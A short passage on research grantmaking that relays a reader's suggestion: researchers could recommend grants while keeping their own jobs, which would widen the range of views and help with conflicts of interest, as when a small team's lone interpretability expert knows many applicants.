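A reader who had criticised the funder suggested having researchers recommend grants alongside their own work. Many experienced researchers would not leave their jobs to become grantmakers, but some would be willing to do this. Such regranting would bring in people who disagree with the funder's staff about which problems matter, and it would help with conflicts of interest. In a team of three, the only person who understands interpretability well may have worked with half the applicants. If that person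 steps aside, nobody else can properly judge those applicants' proposals.
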